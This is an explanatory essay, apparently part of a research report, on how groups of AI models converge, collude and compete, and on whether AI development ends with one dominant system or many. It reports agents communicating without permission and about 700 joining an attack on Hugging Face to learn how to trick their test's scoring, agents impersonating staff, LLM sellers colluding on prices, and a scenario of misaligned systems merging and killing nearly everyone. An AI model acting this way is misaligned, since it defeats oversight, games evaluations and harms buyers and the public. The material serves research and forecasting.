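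Another language model scored the style of each reply. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led their partners to flatter more. The models' opinions did not all change in the same way. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions, and GPT models sometimes came to support a proposal they were supposed to oppose. xAI's Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive.

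### Claude talking to itself

The best-known end state of a conversation between models comes from Claude Opus 4. In the model's system card, a report on its behaviour and safety tests, Anthropic (2025) describes connecting two copies and telling them little more than that they were free to do what they wanted. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

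Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and it had seen the same behaviour in other Claude models. Even in automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of cases. However, when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual material appeared, so the full pattern depended partly on their having to keep talking.

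Anthropic's report does not propose a mechanism, but Ko and Geiping describe two proposed explanations. One is feedback, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, effusiveness would double in about seven replies and grow 17-fold in 30. In *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer also describes "some sort of feedback loop". The other explanation is that without a human to respond to, the model falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most.

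The explanations are compatible, because training could create the tendency that feedback then amplifies. But feedback does not make every tendency more extreme. When Ko and Geiping gave models no side to defend, each settled at its own level of support for the proposals. A model can also have more than one end state. Ko and Geiping cite a study that found several in DeepSeek-V3, which could be predicted from the start of the conversation.

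### How groups settle on a convention

In the naming game, players gain by agreeing, even though no answer is better than another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of one language model play the game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the time each agent had played about 30 times.

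Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents started out neutral. After one history of two failed attempts, they chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the mirror image of that history they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. These asymmetries accumulated until the group usually settled on M.

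The researchers then tested how stable a convention was by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, so that letter was not an attractor for them. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the stronger letter has a larger and deeper basin of attraction.

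Critics objected that the models might be reproducing material about the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias and the tipping points in response. Memory of published studies could explain why agents try to agree, but it explains less well why they favour a particular letter or why the tipping point varies so much between models.

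The results also differ from those for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) estimated the tipping point for seven of twelve models, and none of the seven fell in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Every model that reached agreement did so between 2 and 28 times as fast as the classical mathematical model of the game. Conventions among AI agents could therefore form before people noticed there was a choice to make.

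### Whose convention wins

When a group consists of identical models with no built-in preference, chance determines which option wins. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) finds that this random drift is weaker in larger groups. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a group of different models, with eight agents from each of three models. They gave each model a meaningless five-letter label and filled each agent's memory with its model's label. The instructions did not mention agreement or offer any reward.

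Minegishi and colleagues found that the strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families they tested. When 12 agents from a larger model faced 12 from a smaller one, the larger model won 67 to 83 per cent of games. Greater knowledge cannot explain this, since no label was correct. They found that stronger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. For example, if 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same, a weak model might output that label 60 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent.

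They describe this with a number w for each model, which they call assertion strength. With two labels, their equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (w₁x − w₂(1 − x))

where x is the share of the first model's label in what the group says. The first label spreads when w₁x is greater than w₂(1 − x). For Google's Gemma 4 family, w is 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. From an even start, the largest model's label therefore spreads. But if the smallest model's label began with more than 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 58 per cent, it would spread instead. On this account, 14 copies of the weaker model could outweigh 10 of the stronger one. The experiments used equal numbers of each, so this is a prediction of the equation and not a finding.

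A group of similar-sized models from different families had no clear leader. Gemma 4 won 39 per cent of games, Qwen 2.5 won 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 won 25 per cent, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Size seems to matter more than family, although these three models come from only two developers.

Influence in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its debate partners but was the least successful of the three Claude models in the naming game. Outcomes also depend on which agents can interact. Any agent could meet any other in these games, whereas *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places agents in networks and treats groups that have still not agreed after 100,000 rounds as a separate outcome.

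### Managing a common resource

Agreement is harder when each agent gains by taking more than its share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. In the fishing version, agents privately decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results. The fish can recover from a moderate catch, but if the agents take too much, the fish die out and the simulation ends. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in only about half of their runs.

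A simple example shows why cooperation is fragile. Suppose the lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If five agents take 9 tons each, 55 tons remain and the lake refills. If a bad month reduces the stock to 92 tons, it still recovers, because any stock above 90 tons grows back. If the agents take 10 tons each, the lake refills only if it was full before the catch. Once the stock drops to 98 tons, it shrinks every month until none is left. A full lake is an attractor at the smaller catch but not at the larger one, although in normal months it refills under both.

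Later work has kept the basic design, usually with copies of a single model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, each running its own instance of the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how relationships between agents affect cooperation in groups of three or five. It also uses one model per group, so that differences in ability cannot lead some agents to dominate or exploit others. This makes the effect of relationships easier to measure but removes the differences that would matter most among rival developers' systems.

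### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without ever communicating. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a month at a high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, but the rival then cuts its own price and both earn 6 a month from then on. Undercutting gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later month. If a seller values each month's profit at a fraction δ of the previous month's, it keeps the high price when

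10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Patient sellers can therefore maintain a high price simply because each expects the other to retaliate.

Economists had shown by 2020 that simple learning programs could discover collusive prices, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises that work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models did so quickly and without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt changed how high prices went, and the models' concern about price wars contributed to the effect. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the market between them.

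In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices persist when sellers differ. Most of the sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | +7% |
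| One language model, one simple learning program that keeps learning | +8% |
| One large model, one small model | +21% |
| Three patient models | +36% |
| Five patient models | +3% |

Differences between the sellers in patience, information or type of program brought the high prices down, but a difference in model size hardly affected them. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. This pair took about 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large models. A market of AI sellers with unequal abilities could therefore remain stable while buyers pay high prices.

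These protections may weaken as models improve. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, and a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one still priced 36 per cent above it. Explicitly instructing two patient sellers to avoid collusion brought their prices down to 29 per cent below the competitive level, but companies that profit from high prices have little reason to give that instruction.

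How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Models that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that were given only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves.

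Markets that combined different set-ups sometimes produced a cycle. One seller held a high price, the other learned to charge slightly less, and the first occasionally cut its price to win customers before raising it again. The prices keep changing, but the cycle is stable, like the swing of a pendulum clock.

### What mixing developers changes

The naming games usually converge on one behaviour, and so do markets with two patient sellers. Differences persist more in the debates, where models influence each other's style but still end up different from one another. The mixed pricing set-ups fall in between, with two sellers taking different roles within one regular cycle.

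There is little evidence on mixing models from different developers, because most of these experiments vary model size, instructions or information. Ko and Geiping's debates are the main exception. Only one of their 17 pairs came from a single developer, OpenAI, and its gap shrank by 68 per cent, compared with an average of about 21 per cent for the other 16 pairs. This suggests that systems from different developers may keep more of their differences, although one pair is too few to generalise from, and both OpenAI models were small.

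Attractors in conversations and small games are evidence about the dynamics between models, but none of these experiments provides much evidence about who would hold power in the world. An agent can adopt another's meaningless label without giving up anything it needs, but a system that handed over its computers would lose its means of pursuing any goal. The games also leave out factors that the formal models of conflict depend on, such as how fast each side improves and whether it can disable its rivals.

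Agents can also agree on a behaviour without merging. Drivers who all keep to the left still compete for parking spaces, and two AI sellers that hold a high price would still gain by taking each other's customers. Groups of agents have acted together outside such games, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but coordination on that one task did not establish a lasting shared goal either. The naming games are more relevant to a smaller kind of influence. If a company lets a mixed group of agents settle its formats, procedures or standards, the strongest model's habits may prevail without anyone having chosen them.

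## What past technology races, the AI industry and deployed agents have shown

Past technology races involved factors that games between language models leave out, such as money, factories, armies and years of preparation, but none was over a technology that could help improve itself.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the world's richest state was the only one with nuclear weapons. That lead looks more like a decisive strategic advantage than any other modern lead, yet while it lasted the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

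The American lead in nuclear weapons was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and in 1948 only about 30 of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to force a surrender by itself, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

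In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defence combined. The Soviet Union's lag in building an atomic bomb was 49 months. The attack time has to include building enough bombs, and after nearly four years American planners still did not think they had enough. The Soviet army could also retaliate in Europe from the start, which was a kind of defence. The United States could have built bombs faster if it had meant to use them for conquest, but it reduced its armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than 2 million.

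The philosopher Bertrand Russell and some American officers argued for threatening or starting a war with the Soviet Union while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. President Truman's government did neither. A surprise attack would have killed millions of civilians, exposed allies to occupation and required a public tired of war to support another one. American officials also thought they had more time. A CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. One reason for the error was that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the American design, which probably saved the Soviet project a year or two.

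In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. No state could have vetoed the punishment of violators, so the authority would have been something like a singleton for one technology. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first destroy all bombs within three months and settle the controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out.

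Each side had a real reason to object to the order the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its advantage with no way to check for secret projects. States negotiating about AI would face the same difficulty, because inspectors need time to establish that nobody is hiding a project. Two AI systems could avoid it by handing everything to a jointly built successor at the same moment.

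The American nuclear monopoly is a single case, but it shows that a large technical lead does not always bring control. It is less reassuring about AI, because a lead in AI could be easier to turn into control. AI systems could help to design their successors, which bombs cannot do, and could take on much of the work of administrators, police and soldiers. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's computers might kill nobody, so moral objections to it would be weaker than those to a nuclear attack. And unlike Truman's government, an AI system that acted on its own objective would not have to answer to voters.

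An AI lead is much more vulnerable to theft than a nuclear lead was, because a thief could copy a finished AI model in hours or days, while bomb material took years to produce. The AI leads that researchers have measured are also far shorter than the four years that the US nuclear monopoly lasted.

### How long AI leaders stay ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by mid-2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

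The top of the index has changed again since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted some of the organisation's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the index, apparently Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI once put their average lag at three months, or 7 index points. Since January 2026 the average has been four months and 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some abilities, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The cyber lag matters more than the average for a conflict between AI systems, because a cyberattack is probably the quickest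 way to disable a rival. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

| Comparison | Lead or lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at the top of the index | About 12 months | From March 2023 |
| Median model at the top of the index | About 7 weeks | February 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | 4 months | 2026 |
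| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese behind American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 |

Millidge's formula converts these times into capability advantages. If capability doubles every four months, a lead of seven weeks makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as the follower, a lead of seven months about 3.4 times, and a lead of 14 months about 11 times. If the chance of winning a conflict is proportional to capability, a leader with a 1.3-fold advantage wins 57 per cent of the time and one with a 3.4-fold advantage wins 77 per cent. Neither chance would be high enough to make conflict attractive to a developer with a lot to lose.

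Ratings by users also suggest a close race. Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index (2026) reports scores from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

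All of these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best model to itself could be further ahead than the index indicates. The seven-week figure also applies to models, not companies, so a company that replaced its own leading model with a better one would stay in front for longer. Some changes at the top may be little more than measurement error. Epoch AI revised its method in November 2026 partly to estimate uncertainty better.

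### Concentration among a few developers

The leading AI developers can be close to one another while still pulling ahead of everyone else. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, with American developers producing 50 of the models and Chinese developers 30. Staying at the front has become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Few organisations can raise that much money, and most universities and governments have not tried.

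Computing power is unevenly spread between countries too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This difference may help explain why Chinese developers have found it hard to catch up, although comparing two sites does not measure the overall gap between the two countries.

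Spending is not yet pulling any of the leading companies far ahead of the others. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would double roughly every two and a half years, which is slow for an industry where the top model changes every few weeks.

Money could still widen the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce a still more capable model. The loop can operate within a single company. It is weak for now because most of the money that AI developers spend comes from investors, who can back a company that is behind.

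Copying works against concentration in the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. In the extreme case, a follower that learned the result of every experiment could match the leader with a tenth of the computing. Leaders therefore have a strong reason to keep their work secret. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models.

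Political opposition may also slow the largest builders. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays would help developers that already had their chips in place, as well as those in countries with less opposition.

The AI industry in 2026 most resembles the candidate end point in which a few systems are in balance, with a larger group some months behind. It is less clear that the balance would return after a disturbance.

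### AI's share of AI research

One developer could pull far ahead of its rivals if it automated much of its research with AI before they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much of their research companies have automated. The evidence therefore comes from inside the companies, and most of it is self-reported.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much AI contributes to its own research and development. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less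 than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

If that 26 per cent of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. In its risk report that August, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, did not yet believe that the speed had doubled.

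METR then examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that capability was growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

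This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the public cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals could copy at least some of those causes. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gains, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

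Employees' own impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, a far greater speedup than METR measured. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

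METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. If only Anthropic had sped up, it would pull ahead of its rivals each year by almost 11 months of progress at the old pace. If all the leading developers had sped up equally, a capability gap that once took four months to cover would take about two, so lags would be shorter in months even though the gap was the same size. A shared speed-up is more likely among the top developers, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI apparently led the index in November. Companies also sell their models to one another's researchers, directly or indirectly, so only an unreleased model gives its developer an exclusive advantage.

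### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Faster research does not have to keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, ask when progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to p above 1 in the growth model. Their condition is

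return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. Each time efficiency triples, research effort must also triple to keep progress at the same pace, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Tripling efficiency also adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so for the better model to supply the extra effort by itself, each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

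To estimate the actual figure, the group compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. The group thinks this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain, spread evenly over 16 points, is only 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. On these numbers p is below 1, and a lead that came only from better algorithms would shrink in relative terms.

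The margin is small, however. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms improving tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent and the 9 per cent gain would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain would have been 6 per cent a point at first and 19 per cent a point at the end. In a note for METR (2026), two of the group's members describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

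An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts, because AI systems might be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the computing, and AI removes almost all the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. After that, progress depends on the other step. Data, experiments and human judgement could each limit progress in turn. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, which would give the advantage to whoever had the most chips.

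*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the start of such a process would be hard to see. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for epidemics, that is above 1 when each development cycle amplifies the improvements of the one before. If the number were 1.1 and a cycle took four months, an improvement would need more than two years to double in effect, so a developer could cross the threshold well before anyone noticed an acceleration. Rapid progress can also have other causes, so METR's figure of 1.9 does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

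Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in power. This is plausible if p rises above 1, but it is their judgement rather than a result, because their models don't include competing developers.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

Developers now run so many of their own agents that the agents could act as a group. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It said an automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

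The clearest case of unauthorised joint action came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of cyber abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and their agreement with the company limited them to examining the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

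Judged roughly by whether they shared goals and acted together, the 700 agents came close to being a single system during the attack. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, which divided up work, shared what they learned and continued for days. Some agents gave up on their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score.

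But the agents shared a plan without sharing an ultimate goal. Each had its own task, and they cooperated because the same scoring program was an obstacle to all of them. About 500 of the agents that were in contact did not join, although some may have had no opportunity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, so cooperation did not require identical copies either. The group is best described as a temporary coalition, held together by that obstacle and similar ways of reasoning.

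A coalition like this is enough to affect the balance of power. Outsiders who counted companies would have seen one actor, OpenAI, and been wrong about who was making the decisions. The incident is also a reason to doubt that separating copies prevents them from combining. It provides no evidence about whether rival developers' systems would merge, because all the agents came from one company and had no conflicting goals to bargain over.

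Epoch AI reports that three smaller incidents followed in October 2026, in which agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated staff but did not get any private data.

### If progress became much faster

The leads were measured while people still did most of the important research. As in the growth model with copying, we would expect a close race in that period whether or not a breakaway is coming. Someone who thought lasting balance and a late breakaway equally likely should therefore still think so after seeing the lead change hands 17 times.

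Measurement might also be too slow. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, and the results came out a week later. At a doubling time of four months, capability grows by a little over half in 78 days. At a doubling time of one month, it grows about sixfold, and the results would be out of date by the time the study was finished.

Political responses have been even slower. The UN commission took more than six months to vote on the Baruch Plan, longer than any AI model since GPT-4 has led the index. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within days.

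Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. A rising return on each gain in capability would appear in these figures while the leading developers were still close together, which would give earlier warning than a change in the lead.

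## Surveys, forecasts and written scenarios

Measurements of the current gaps between AI developers do little to predict how the race between them will end. Researchers have therefore surveyed people about what they expect, written scenarios of the next few years, and run games in which players act out the race.

Surveys record what respondents believe, and expertise in AI does not guarantee good answers here. Nobody has a track record of predicting how power will be distributed among advanced AI systems. Most surveys and forecasting questions concern dates or the chance of extinction, not how many systems would hold power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because it covered human extinction without specifying a mechanism.

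### How researchers ranked the routes to catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did ask about mechanisms. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. As they explain in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five routes was to have led to it:

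- A single hostile system quickly becomes capable of world domination, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Several systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and people lose all of theirs.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between people catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

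The median estimates for the five routes were similar, at between 10 and 12.5 per cent each, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely. For every route, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two routes 10 per cent or less. The middle half of the estimates for the single-system route ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents also reported little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

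These figures give the probability of each route if AI causes a catastrophe, not the probability of a unipolar outcome. Someone who thought that AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave the single-system route 10 per cent, would put the chance of a catastrophe by that route at 2 per cent. The same person could still think one system was likely to dominate, if they expected it to be friendly or under human control. The routes can also overlap, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. A war, for example, could leave one AI system in charge.

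About 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system route since their first year in the field. This may be because they had more routes to consider, rather than because they had stopped believing in it. Most of the other routes had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and any probability given to a new route has to come from the old ones.

Interest seems to be growing in the risk that people will use AI to seize power. In February 2026, 43 of 59 people at a summit on existential risk wanted more effort to go into preventing this, including the creation of a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less effort to go into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Their answers concern priorities, so they may reflect how neglected a risk is more than how probable it is. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited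 people with similar views and had recommended reading that argued for prioritising the risk of people seizing power.

### Polls on a world of many systems

In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked more directly about multipolar outcomes. In June 2026 they invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, to agree or disagree with the statement "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". Tidmarsh explained only after voting had begun that full agreement meant the statement was definitely true and 30 per cent disagreement meant it was probably false.

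One voter cited models of AI races in which competitors neglect safety even though they would bear much of the risk themselves. Another replied that reasonable parties could have capable AI systems negotiate for them. A third doubted that a multipolar world would last, because rival systems might replace themselves with a joint successor.

The votes are hard to interpret even when voters give their reasons. One voter expected fierce competition in the short term, then either a dominant winner or more cooperation, and averaged the short-term and long-term predictions into a vote of slight disagreement. Someone who had no idea what would happen could have voted the same way. The statement also concerns how bad a multipolar world would be, so a person could agree with it and still think such a world unlikely.

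Another statement, "Partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection", bears on whether AI systems will have fixed goals. Tidmarsh gave the example of an AI system that shares 70 per cent of people's values in 2030 and still has the same values in 3030. A voter who disagreed expected systems to keep learning as they worked, which could change their values unpredictably. Another argued that a system is either inside an "alignment basin" or outside it, so partial alignment makes little sense. Tidmarsh told this voter to disagree completely if they believed that anything short of full alignment would lose all value. But a system could destroy everything people value because its flawed goals never changed. People who expected goals to stay fixed and people who expected them to change could therefore both have disagreed with the statement.

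Anyone on the forum could vote, so the results describe only the readers who chose to take part. A second round in July showed how much the choice of respondents can matter. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put new statements to forum readers and to a panel of 14 researchers. None of the statements was about whether there would be one AI system or many. CaML, which ran the polls, reports in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* that readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement. On whether extra work on preventing extreme suffering was more important than extra work on existential risk, readers averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2, on a scale from −5 to 5. Many of the panel members specialised in suffering or animal welfare, which probably explains much of the difference.

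### Scenarios and what produces their endings

A written scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, and writing one requires specifying who does what and when. It does not show that the events are likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. A scenario is therefore most useful for describing the mechanism behind its ending, which could operate even if the details were different.

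In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine an American company that automates its AI research and stays only slightly ahead of a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, both countries' leading systems are misaligned, and they negotiate a treaty on behalf of their governments. The treaty's main provision replaces both systems with one they design together, Consensus-1. It officially serves humanity but actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

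The scenario describes a voluntary merger of the kind Dai proposed in 2008. Such a merger happens when neither system can easily defeat the other, so a close race is weak evidence against a singleton. The scenario requires systems that can verify their successor's goal and two governments that accept advice they cannot check.

In the other ending, the American company slows down and builds a system it can control. The Chinese system is still misaligned, but it cooperates in return for resources in deep space. A small group of people ends up controlling the most powerful system. The two endings diverge in the autumn of 2027, when the people overseeing the American company decide whether to slow down.

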